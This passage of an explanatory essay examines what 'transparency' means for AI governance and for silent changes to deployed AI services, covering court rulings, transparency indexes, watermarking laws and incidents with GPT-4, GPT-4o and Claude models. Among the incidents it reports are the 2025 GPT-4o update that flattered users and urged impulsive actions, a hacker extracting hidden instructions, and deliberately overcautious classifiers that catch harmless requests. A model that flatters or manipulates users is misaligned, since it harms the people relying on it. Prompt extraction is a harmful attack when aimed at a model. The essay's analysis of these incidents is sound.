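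The Vienna court handling the case appointed an expert, who wanted much more, including at least the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the company told her. The court thought that only this information would make it possible to verify the company's account.

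The Court of Justice of the European Union emphasised understanding instead. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. But "the mere communication of an algorithm" is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Earlier guidelines for data protection authorities had suggested that companies need not hand over the full algorithm. Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access* observes that the Court went further, holding that handing over a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not be enough.

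The ruling shows that a person can receive a system's internals and still lack transparency. The internals can still matter for the expert's separate worry, which was that an explanation can be clear but false. CK could not have detected a false explanation without something to check it against. The Court's solution was that if the company thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much CK may see. Austria therefore could not keep its rule that normally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

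### What source code leaves out

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a decision process is fair. Even an expert may be unable to work out everything a complicated program will do from its code, and tests can cover only some of the possible inputs. The result may also depend on something outside the program. In a visa lottery, for example, the software picks winners using random numbers. Someone who lost could read every line of the code and still not know whether the officials ran that code, or whether they ran it several times until a friend won.

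Machine learning makes the problem worse, because the code may show how the developer trained a model but not the rule that training produced. Disclosure can also do harm. If a tax authority published the program that selects people for audit, tax cheats could adjust their returns to avoid being audited.

Kroll and colleagues proposed cryptographic tools as an alternative. Before making any decisions, an agency publishes a "commitment", a short string of characters that it computes from its decision rule. The string does not reveal the rule, but if the agency later switched rules, the new rule would not match the string. With each decision, the agency also publishes a "zero-knowledge proof", which is mathematical evidence that the committed rule gives this result for this person's data, without revealing the rule. In the lottery, officials would commit in advance to a method for obtaining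 the random numbers. Someone who lost could then check that the officials had followed the procedure without seeing the code, and a court could still demand to see it.

These tools can prove that an agency followed its rule, but the rule may be unfair. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code, so technical constraints cannot guarantee that a system does not discriminate. If an employer has favoured men for years, a model that learns from its hiring records may do the same, and a proof that the model ran correctly would not reveal this. Detecting such bias requires knowing whom the system accepted and rejected.

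Permission to inspect a system achieves little until someone with the skill and time uses it. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the well-known example of Heartbleed, a flaw that a programmer introduced in 2011 into OpenSSL, security software used by hundreds of thousands of web servers. Anyone could read the code, and many businesses had reason to want it secure, but nobody reported the flaw until 2014. This is limited evidence against open code, since outsiders did eventually find the flaw and could study it because the code was public.

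### Why documents may not be enough

Formulas and source code are hard to use, so an alternative is to rely on documents that the developer writes for each audience. Most of the AI Act's duties work this way, as do those in California's SB 53. Supporters of inspection object that the developer then chooses what to measure, how to describe it and what to leave out. Readers can compare the document with the product's behaviour, but they have no independent way to check its claims about things they cannot see.

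Katyal (2019), in *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy*, argues that trade secrecy has too much power over software that decides matters of public interest. She discusses a 2017 debate in New York City over a bill that originally required agencies to publish the source code of their automated decision systems. The version that passed set up a task force to study the matter instead. She favours narrower limits on secrecy rather than an overhaul of intellectual property law. Larsson and Heintz also report research on how organisations can use transparency strategically to produce opacity. They cite a warning from a study of American data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, that transparency policies there might at worst create only "an illusion of reform".

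Documents can leave out information that outsiders need to check test results. Developers advertise their models' scores on standard sets of questions. If those questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, which makes the score a weaker measure of its ability. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that 12 of 13 developers published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Even if a developer published a figure for the overlap, outsiders would have to trust it unless somebody else could examine the training data, because access to the weights alone would be a poor substitute.

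Inspection is justified when the purpose is to verify what a developer says, because someone independent then needs access to whatever the statement is about, which is sometimes the system's internals. But the public doesn't necessarily need the same access, and a customer who receives the weights may still lack the information she needs. The common view is therefore wrong to equate governance transparency with inspectable internals, which only certain audiences need for certain purposes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* also reports that efforts to make AI transparent have shifted away from disclosing source code and data, partly because such disclosure fell short of its goals in government.

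### Scoring the developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, measures how much developers tell the public about their most important models. Its 2025 edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point: 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

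Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public material. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then clarify or correct their disclosures, which raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers also had an AI agent search for information. On average, the agent found relevant material that the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and it missed material that the team had found on eight. Public information can evidently be hard to find, which is presumably why Hayes and colleagues ask for it to be accessible as well as available.

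The average score was about 41. IBM received 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, while xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data. They earned an average of 15 per cent of the available points on its size, its make-up and access to it, compared with 69 per cent on acceptable-use policies. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for such information and take on some of the model's risks.

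The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues describe the fall in 2025 as a reversal of progress. Part of the fall must come from changes to the index. They replaced 55 of the indicators, kept only nine unchanged, made several stricter and added companies not scored before. But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its score was among the highest.

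A developer can rank highly on the index without letting outsiders inspect its model's internals. Writer kept its weights private and came second, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released theirs for anyone to examine and finished in the bottom half. Although developers who release weights score higher on average, Wan and colleagues conclude that openness and transparency are different things. The design of the index partly guarantees this result, because releasing the weights directly earns one point, the same as publishing an organisation chart. Someone who wanted to study a model's inner workings would value the weights far more than the chart.

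A score also doesn't measure whether a disclosure is true or whether the company behaves well. A company that uses a lot of energy gets the point for energy use if it publishes the figure. It can also get a point for information it doesn't have if it says so and names the firm that does. Documents that developers give privately to the AI Office earn no points, because the index measures what the public can see. The scores cover only one model per company, its flagship as of May 2025. Some companies, such as Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part.

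All 13 companies earned the point for publishing a log of changes to their model, but six of them, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not disclose how they number and retire versions. Customers of these six might read that a model has changed without knowing which version they are using.

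## Whether the two senses conflict

Turilli and Floridi called the two meanings "irreconcilable" without giving an argument, but it is easy to construct one:

1. If something is transparent in the computing sense, people do not notice it.
2. If something is transparent in the governance sense, people know about it.
3. Nothing can be both unnoticed and known.
4. So nothing can be transparent in both senses.

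The third step is false as it stands. Most people know that the Earth turns because they learned it from teachers and books, though nobody feels it turn. Similarly, a customer can read on a company's website that its AI service now uses a cache and still be unable to detect the cache from the service's answers.

The first two steps also leave out much of the definitions. In the computing sense, a thing is transparent to a particular user if that user cannot notice it through the interface. In the governance sense, a thing is transparent to a particular audience if that audience can get the information it needs about it, even if nobody reads that information. Whether the two senses conflict in a given case depends on what is transparent, to whom, and about what.

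Suppose a hospital's software sends doctors' notes to an AI service for summaries. If the company running the service moves the model to machines in another country and the summaries stay the same, the move is transparent to the doctors in the computing sense. If a privacy regulator wants to know where patients' data goes, the company can give her the new data centre's address without changing anything on the doctors' screens.

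The two senses are compatible even when the user and the audience are the same person. Suppose the company also emails the hospital's IT manager, who uses the service himself. He now knows about the move and may time the replies to look for signs of it. But he could have timed them before the email, so the email has not changed what the interface lets him detect.

The two senses conflict when people have to learn a fact through the interface itself. Suppose a shop replaces its customer-service staff with a chatbot so fluent that customers do not notice. The replacement is transparent in the computing sense, but Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires that customers be told they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A notice at the top of the chat window would satisfy the Act, but customers would then know about the replacement. The shop could still hide other details, such as which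 machine runs the chatbot or that the chatbot moved to a new one last week.

Apart from such cases, the two kinds of transparency can occur in any combination. The grid below gives an example of each combination, using changes to the hospital's service.

| | The hospital can get the information it needs | The hospital cannot get it |
|---|---|---|
| **The hospital cannot notice the change through the interface** | The company moves the model to new machines, the summaries stay the same, and a dated notice gives the new location. | The company makes the same move and tells nobody. |
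| **The hospital can notice the change through the interface** | A new model writes shorter summaries, and the company publishes error rates for both models in advance. | The summaries become shorter overnight, and the company will not say why. |

A noticeable change can leave users badly informed. When the summaries suddenly become shorter, the doctors can see that something has changed, but not whether the service now leaves out doses. People who object to secret changes usually want the company to tell them more, which it can do without making the change easier to notice.

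### Seeing through a tool and seeing into it

The idea that the two senses conflict may be appealing partly because of a different property, transparency-in-use, which a tool has when its user attends to the task rather than the tool. For example, a skilled carpenter thinks about the nail and the board rather than the hammer, and a practised driver follows a navigation app while watching the road.

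In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart (2022) distinguish seeing through a technology from seeing into it. They call the second reflective transparency, and it covers most of what regulators ask for. The two seem to be in tension because seeing into a system requires some conscious access to it, while seeing through it requires attention to drift away, but they argue that people need both.

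Andrada and colleagues' main example is Google Maps. A driver needs directions she can follow without thinking about the app, and they expect that an app would be very dangerous if it obtrusively announced every change of route. When she plans a trip at home, she may want to know why the app prefers one route, change how it chooses, or find out how well it performs. The app can meet both needs by showing more when she is planning than when she is driving.

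Andrada and colleagues connect these needs to two forms of agency. Basic agency is the capacity to act, which the driver exercises when she follows the directions. Strong agency includes reflecting on and reorganising one's projects, and she exercises it when she asks whether the app is choosing her routes well. Too much insight at the wrong moment can interfere with acting, but too little can leave her unable to question the system she follows.

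They recommend that the AI systems people use all the time should offer some of each kind of transparency, though "probably not high degrees of both simultaneously". They cite no experiment for this, but it is plausible, since a driver, for example, cannot concentrate on the road and the route-finding algorithm at once.

Each property can also occur without the other, as the philosopher Michael Wheeler pointed out in a 2019 article that Andrada and colleagues quote. A mechanic may understand exactly how her bicycle works, but if the chain keeps coming off, she cannot ride it without thinking about it. Most people who type on a phone all day could not explain how the phone works. For AI, Andrada and colleagues give the example of Edgerank, the algorithm that selected posts for Facebook's users. People read their friends' news without thinking about the algorithm, and could do very little to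 see how it chose posts or to adjust it. Andrada and colleagues suggest that some industrial decision-support systems are probably open to inspection but awkward to use.

Seeing into a technology can also mean learning facts that are not in its code. Andrada and colleagues include among these facts the energy it consumes, the labour used to make it, and its effects on its users. Someone who relies on satellite navigation for years may become worse at finding her own way, and she could read the app's source code without discovering this.

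Transparency-in-use depends on how much attention a user pays to the tool, whereas transparency in the computing sense depends on what anyone could detect through the interface. A doctor who has used the summary service for a year may no longer think about its panel on her screen, while a trainee on his first day has to think about every button. Neither can detect that the service moved to new machines last night, however hard they look.

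This limits how far the navigation example answers the original argument. Andrada and colleagues propose a compromise because attention is scarce. A hidden cache doesn't take up the doctor's attention, and neither does a published description that she can read whenever she likes. The company can therefore provide a high degree of both kinds of transparency without a trade-off.

One of their worries does apply here. They warn that when people rely on tools they no longer notice, and cannot see how those tools work, the tools may bias people's actions in ways people cannot detect. Likewise, customers who cannot notice a change have no reason to ask about it, so they depend more on the company to tell them.

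### Invisible marks that disclose

Engineers who design digital watermarks call a watermark "transparent" if people cannot see or hear it. California's AI Transparency Act relies on hidden marks of this kind to tell people where images come from. The Act therefore seems to use one kind of transparency to achieve the other.

A simplified watermark shows how this can work. Suppose an AI system produces a picture with a million pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. The company uses a secret key to pick half the pixels at random, then makes those brighter by 1 and the rest darker by 1, a change too small for anyone to see. Software that has the key compares the average brightness of the two halves. The averages would differ by about 0.1 in an unmarked picture with a typical spread of brightness, but they differ by about 2 in the marked picture, far too much to be chance. Real watermarks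 are more elaborate because they have to survive cropping and compression.

The watermark and the picture's origin can both be transparent to the same person, because the word means something different for each. She cannot notice the watermark when she looks at the picture, so the watermark is transparent to her. If she has the software, she can also find out the picture's origin, so the origin is transparent to her in the other sense.

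SB 942, the 2024 law that created the Act, distinguished hidden disclosures from visible ones. It defined "manifest" as easy for a person to perceive, understand or recognise, and "latent" as "present but not manifest", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis written for legislators. The original text, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* reproduces, required companies to offer users a manifest label for AI-generated images, video and audio, and to include a latent disclosure whether or not the user wanted the label.

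These duties began in August 2026, and California changed them within two months. SB 1000 (text at CalMatters, 2026) became law on 30 September and took effect immediately. Companies no longer have to offer the visible label, but they must still include the latent disclosure. This disclosure must be permanent or extremely hard to remove, and it must give the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. SB 1000 also removed the threshold that had limited the law to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

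The bill's author, State Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels imply that labelled content is suspect and unlabelled content is authentic, whether or not either is true. This is a fair objection, but it also applies to hidden marks. Someone who checks a picture and finds no mark may conclude that it is genuine, when another company's system made it or somebody removed the mark.

A latent disclosure also does little for a person scrolling through pictures, because she must first suspect that a picture is artificial and then run a verification tool. Each company has to provide such a tool for free, but the tool only has to recognise the output of that company's own system. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a plan in which labels appear prominently online, and a 2025 state law requires large platforms to read the hidden data. If a platform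 reads the data and displays a notice, the viewer learns where the picture came from even though the data stay hidden. Without the platform, the information is available to her but not very accessible.

The required version information could also expose a hidden change of model. Suppose a company replaces its image generator with a new version whose pictures look the same. A customer who only looks at the pictures cannot notice the replacement, but one who runs the verification tool can read the new version from the mark. The replacement is then transparent, in the computing sense, only to the first customer. But this would not help the hospital, because the duty covers images, video and audio but not text.

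The EU has taken a similar approach to hidden marks. Maxwell (2026), in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*, reports that Becker worked with EU lawmakers on the rules. The California Senate's press release, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, quotes the chairs of a working group on the EU's code of practice, who said that the European marking and detection rules "are aligned with" California's. That was before California dropped its visible label. The EU has kept its disclosure duty for deepfakes, so the two sets of rules are now more alike on marks that software reads than on notices that people see.

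### A network that leaves data alone

People who work on the internet have used "transparency" in another way. In the memo *Internet Transparency* (RFC 2775), Carpenter (2000) used it for what he called the original concept of the internet. Every machine would have an address in a single worldwide scheme, and packets, which are small blocks of data, would flow from source to destination "essentially unaltered". This meaning concerns what happens to the data, whether or not anybody notices.

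Carpenter thought that the internet had lost this transparency, partly because some networks had installed machines that intercepted requests for web pages without the proper mechanisms for doing so. Other engineers called these machines "transparent caches", presumably because users did not have to know about them. Carpenter objected that such devices are "by definition not transparent". Both descriptions are right, since the user cannot notice the cache, but the network no longer passes her data through untouched.

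Another of Carpenter's examples shows that transparency depends on the user, since a device can be transparent to one program and noticeable to another on the same computer. A network address translator lets machines with private addresses use the public internet by rewriting the addresses on their packets. A web browser usually works as before. But some programs also put addresses inside their messages, and these programs can fail when those addresses don't match the ones on the packets. Security software that checks whether anyone has altered a packet may also reject it. Carpenter reported that, largely because of such devices, engineers generally could not use the internet's standard security method all the way from sender to receiver.

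He also wrote that nobody could reliably estimate how common these devices were, since many of them "preserve the illusion of transparency while actually interfering with it". The two main senses are linked in practice, because the better a company hides a device from its users, the harder it is for outsiders to discover it themselves and the more they need the company to disclose it.

A decade later, the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, made this kind of disclosure compulsory. Its 2010 transparency rule, which used the word in the governance sense, required broadband providers to publish accurate information about how they managed traffic, how their services performed and what terms they offered. Under the rule, the information had to be sufficient for consumers to choose a service and for companies to develop products that would run over it.

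A provider could follow the transparency rule and still run a network that is not transparent in Carpenter's sense. For example, it could install a cache that customers' browsers cannot detect and publish a clear description of it. Customers could then find out about the cache, but the network would still intercept their requests. The regulator addressed part of Carpenter's concern in a separate rule against blocking lawful websites, which it did not describe as a transparency rule.

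### Showing some of the seams

Seamful design is an attempt to decide case by case what to hide. A seam is a place where the parts of a system meet, or fail to fit together. Designers usually try to make products seamless, which often means hiding the seams from users. The computer scientist Mark Weiser advocated systems with "beautiful seams" instead, and later designers developed the idea into a method of revealing some seams on purpose. A classic example is a map of where a building's Wi-Fi is strong and weak. A seamless network would hide the weak spots, but someone with the map can choose where to sit before a call.

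Supporters of revealing a system's workings do not want to reveal everything. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites Inman and Ribes's argument that seamful and seamless design are not rivals, since no system reveals all of its workings. Designers of either kind have to choose what to reveal. The RM-ODP standard, for example, hid most failures from a service's clients but required that clients be able to detect a restart from an old checkpoint.

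*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022), a paper on explainable AI, defines seams in AI as mismatches between what designers assumed and the conditions in which people use the system. In its example, a loan officer named Nadia uses an AI system that rejects Ahmed, a good customer with four active loans. The system's explanation of the factors behind the decision looks reasonable to her. But the system was last updated in 2020, when the limit was three loans, and regulations have allowed five since 2021. If Nadia knew this, she could ask for a manual review.

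Access to the system's internals might not have helped her. She could have confirmed that the system applied a limit of three, but she would still have needed to know that three was no longer the right number. A line on her screen that read "loan rules last updated 2020" would have been more useful to her than the code. It would also have made one fact about the system visible in the interface while leaving the rest hidden.

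Ehsan and colleagues tested a process for finding such seams with 43 AI practitioners and users. Participants imagined what could go wrong with a system, worked back to the mismatch that might cause it, and decided which mismatches to show and which to hide. The researchers found that the process helped people foresee harms and identify the reasons for them. But the exercise used scenarios, so it is better evidence that people can find seams than that seeing seams would improve loan officers' decisions.

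Revealing seams also has drawbacks. Ehsan and colleagues cite research in which common kinds of AI explanation led people to rely too much on wrong predictions. They also cite work suggesting that technical explanations burden people who lack the ability or motivation to use them. *Sensible AI* (2022) favours interruptions that make people think, such as prompting a doctor who is looking at a predicted diagnosis to view similar cases with different diagnoses, but it also notes the risk of overloading users. A doctor who sees such a prompt for every patient will probably learn to click past it, and will lose some of the speed that made the system worth using.

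Lincroft and colleagues applied the idea to the internals of language models. A chat window presents a reply as one finished text, although the model runs once for each token it produces. Their tool, PatchLens, lets people without a technical background view and move the model's intermediate states. For example, a user can take a state from the model's processing of a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and drag it into a sentence about the Colosseum. The model then outputs Paris instead of Rome as the Colosseum's location, which shows the user that the state carried information about location.

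In a study with 61 non-experts, Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular tool that teaches how such models are built. PatchLens users found the work less mentally demanding, and 21 of 32 wrote their own prompts, while 1 of 29 Transformer Explainer users did. But the test of what participants had learned was inconclusive, so the study does not show that seeing into the model this way helped people understand it better.

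## Changing an AI model behind an unchanged name

When a hospital's software asks an AI service to summarise a doctor's notes, it sends a short structured message containing the name of a model, the notes, an instruction such as "Summarise these notes and list every dose", and a limit on the length of the reply. The reply also has a fixed form, with some text, the name of a model, a code for why the text ended, and a count of tokens. The company that runs the service documents these fields carefully, because the hospital's program may crash if one disappears.

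The documentation guarantees almost nothing about the text except that it will not exceed the limit. A model that left out every dose would still keep to the documented format. By contrast, a programmer could rewrite Parnas's sorting part and check that the results were the same, because any set of lines has one correct alphabetical order. But notes have many acceptable summaries, and nobody has written down which of them the hospital can count on.

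The hospital relies on more than the format. Its staff may have noticed that the service always puts doses on separate lines, and written a program that copies those lines into a drug chart. If a new model mentions doses in the middle of sentences, the summaries may be just as good, but the chart will be empty. A new model can also make different errors while average accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old model missed 10 doses in every 1,000, nearly all of them insulin, and the doctors learned to check the insulin. If the new model misses 10 in every 1,000 but the missed doses are of other drugs, the doctors will be checking the wrong ones. Both swaps pass the computing test of transparency if the specification is the documented format, but fail if it is what the hospital relies on.

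AI companies publish general descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Developers can train and test models against these, but a hospital can't use them to work out how often a model will omit a dose. The hospital could write a narrower specification, for example that fewer than 1 per cent of summaries may omit a dose, and test each new model on 300 old notes. A model that omitted a dose in 1 per cent of summaries would have only about a 5 per cent chance of making no omissions in 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a test with no omissions would be fairly good evidence that the model meets the specification. But the test would cover only one property, and the hospital has to know that the model is changing before it can run it.

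### Six ways to change what answers

After receiving a request, the service looks up the model name, may check or sort the message, adds its own instructions, and passes everything to a machine that runs the model. The company can change any of these steps without changing the name or the request format.

| Change | What else stays fixed | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| An alias moves to a new snapshot | The customer's prompt | The weights, and so potentially every reply |
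| A router picks a model for each message | The set of models it picks from | Which model answers, even within one conversation |
| A safety filter triggers a fallback | Replies to requests that pass the filter | The ability and style behind replies to flagged requests, including harmless ones |
| The company runs the model at lower numerical precision | The model's design and, roughly, its weights | Small details of the calculation, and sometimes a word and everything after it |
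| The company edits its hidden instructions | The weights | Length, tone, effort and willingness to help |
| The model moves to other hardware | The weights and instructions | Speed, rounding, and any faults in the new machines' software |

An alias is a model name whose underlying model may change, while a snapshot is a fixed, dated version. In OpenAI's API, for instance, the alias "gpt-4o" pointed to the May 2024 snapshot until October 2024, when the company switched it to the August snapshot. Programs that used the alias then got new weights without any change to their code, while those that specified the May snapshot were unaffected.

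Routing can change the answers users get even when no model has changed. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 to ChatGPT in August 2025, a router chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length before replying. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router had been broken for part of the previous day, which had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Fallback is a kind of routing that sends a request to a substitute model when the requested one should not answer it. A classifier, a separate AI system that sorts requests into safe and risky, usually makes that decision.

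Lower precision saves memory and time. A weight stored in 16 bits can take about 65,000 values, and one stored in 8 bits only 256, so the company has to round. A model writes by giving each possible next token a score and, in the simplest set-up, choosing the highest. Suppose that after "Give", the token "5" scores 2.34 and "50" scores 2.31. If rounding the weights lowers the first score to 2.32 and raises the second to 2.33, the model chooses "50", and the dose in the summary is ten times too high. Most choices aren't this close, so most replies would hardly change. But each token affects the ones after it, so a single different choice can change the rest of the reply.

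New hardware can have a similar effect even at the same precision, because it may add numbers in a different order. For example, a machine that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 plus 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 makes no difference. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Real machines keep more digits, but a language model does billions of such additions.

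Hidden instructions may be the easiest thing to change, since they are ordinary text that the company puts before the customer's own. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example from the company's programming tool, Claude Code. On 16 April 2026 the company added a line telling the model to keep the text between its actions to 25 words, and its final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After complaints, engineers removed lines of the instructions one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for two models. They took the line out on 20 April. The line was part of Claude Code, so it did not affect customers who used the same models directly through the company's API, its interface for programs.

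### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early evidence that AI models change while in use comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The paper compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. On a test of whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's replies that ran directly as code fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

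Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become stupider. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointing out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that could not do the arithmetic would score 100 per cent on such a test if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime". When they added numbers that were not prime, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". On the programming test, the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. The marks stopped the reply from running as it stood, but Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code inside was correct.

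Chen and colleagues later repeated the first test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June. The June score is about what guessing would achieve, but the March score is hard to reconcile with the claim that the earlier version was only guessing. The prompt asked the model to work through the problem in steps, which the June version had largely stopped doing. It may still have been able to do so with a different prompt, in which case its behaviour had changed but it had not lost the ability.

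Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the study did not show a loss of capability, meaning what a model can do with the right prompt. But customers have prompts and programs written for the old version. Software that runs the replies as code would have worked about half the time in March and a tenth of the time in June, because of a few formatting marks that no documentation had ruled out. Narayanan and Kapoor made much the same point, that knowing an ability still exists is little comfort to users who have to find a new way to reach it.

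### An update too subtle to announce

ChatGPT's users had even less warning of some later changes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under the same name. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update that made the model markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

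The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The automated test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody was measuring sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

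OpenAI "didn't proactively announce" the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. An engineer might call such an update transparent, assuming that users would not notice it. Users did notice, and by the Sunday after the release the company could see that something was wrong. It edited the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used ChatGPT every day that week could have talked to the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and then the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o.

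The episode also shows the limits of using a published description of behaviour as a specification. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the update clearly went against it. The description gave outsiders a standard by which to criticise the update, but it did not prevent the release, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Users also could not learn from it what had changed. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its hidden instructions, and compared them with those in use after the rollback.

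OpenAI promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. This seems the right lesson, since the company had misjudged which changes users would notice and could do so again.

### The same model, worse answers

In April 2024, customers complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted a reply from Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who said that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. Clinton said he could not see where drift could occur.

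In August and September 2025, faults in the surrounding system made Anthropic's models give worse answers, although nobody had decided to replace the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account. First, the service sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for texts of a different length. At the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16 per cent of the model's requests. Second, a wrong setting on some servers corrupted the choice of tokens. The third fault came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. It sometimes caused errors in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable next tokens on Google's chips, which affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

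Anthropic ran its models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. According to InfoQ, it aimed to make the hardware "transparent to end users", so that everyone would get equally good replies. The faults broke this transparency, in the computing sense of the word, because two customers could send the same request to the same named model and get replies of different quality depending on which machines served them.

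Anthropic was slow to find the cause. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first fault to 5 August, but the notice is from 9 September, after affected requests had risen sharply at the end of August. Willison (2025) quotes two of Anthropic's reasons. Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also overlapped and had different symptoms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause.

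Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, and the incident gives no reason to doubt this. But it shows that customers can infer less about a model's answers from its name, or even from a guarantee that its weights have not changed, than Clinton's description suggested. The detailed account that followed gave customers much of the information they needed, but only after they had noticed the problem themselves.

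### Sensitive messages sent to another model

OpenAI's next controversy concerned a deliberate switch between models. On 2 September 2025, the company announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. It planned to do so because it had found that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

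Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o reported that a different model was answering some of their messages, especially emotional ones, without any notice in the chat. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said publicly that the service was routing messages individually, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI later labelled the rerouted replies.

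The company had therefore published its policy before putting it into effect, but users could not tell from the announcement which of their own messages had gone to another model. Asking ChatGPT helped only those who already suspected a switch. A label on each reply would let users see the switch when it happened. This could be awkward for someone in distress, who might read the label as a judgement on what she had just written. But many of the people who complained had chosen GPT-4o for its manner, and they were no longer getting the model named in the menu.

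### Claude Fable 5's visible and invisible safeguards

Anthropic made its own switching visible from the start, with one exception. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time. In its launch post, Anthropic said classifiers would screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer these instead, and "users will be informed whenever this occurs". The company had made the classifiers overcautious so it could release the model sooner, which meant they would catch some harmless requests, but on average they fired in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

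When Anthropic's apps switch models, users see a notice explaining the switch and a label on the reply with the name of the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The conversation then stays with the substitute model until the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged message pauses the conversation. The notice may still puzzle users, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so something the user never typed can cause a switch.

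Programs get different treatment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long safety document that accompanied the release, explains that the API does not substitute a model by default. It blocks the request and returns a reason. A customer who wants a substitute has to ask for one, and the reply then records the change. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, shows how easily a careless program could still miss it:

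- A blocked request comes back as an ordinary successful reply with a refusal code, and the text may be empty. If the hospital's software checks only for errors, it could file a blank summary.
- If a classifier fires halfway through a reply that the service is sending piece by piece, the beginning has already named Fable 5. The program has to look for a later marker to learn that another model finished the reply.
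- After a fallback, the service may send the rest of the conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. These replies contain no marker for a handover, though they do name the model that wrote them.

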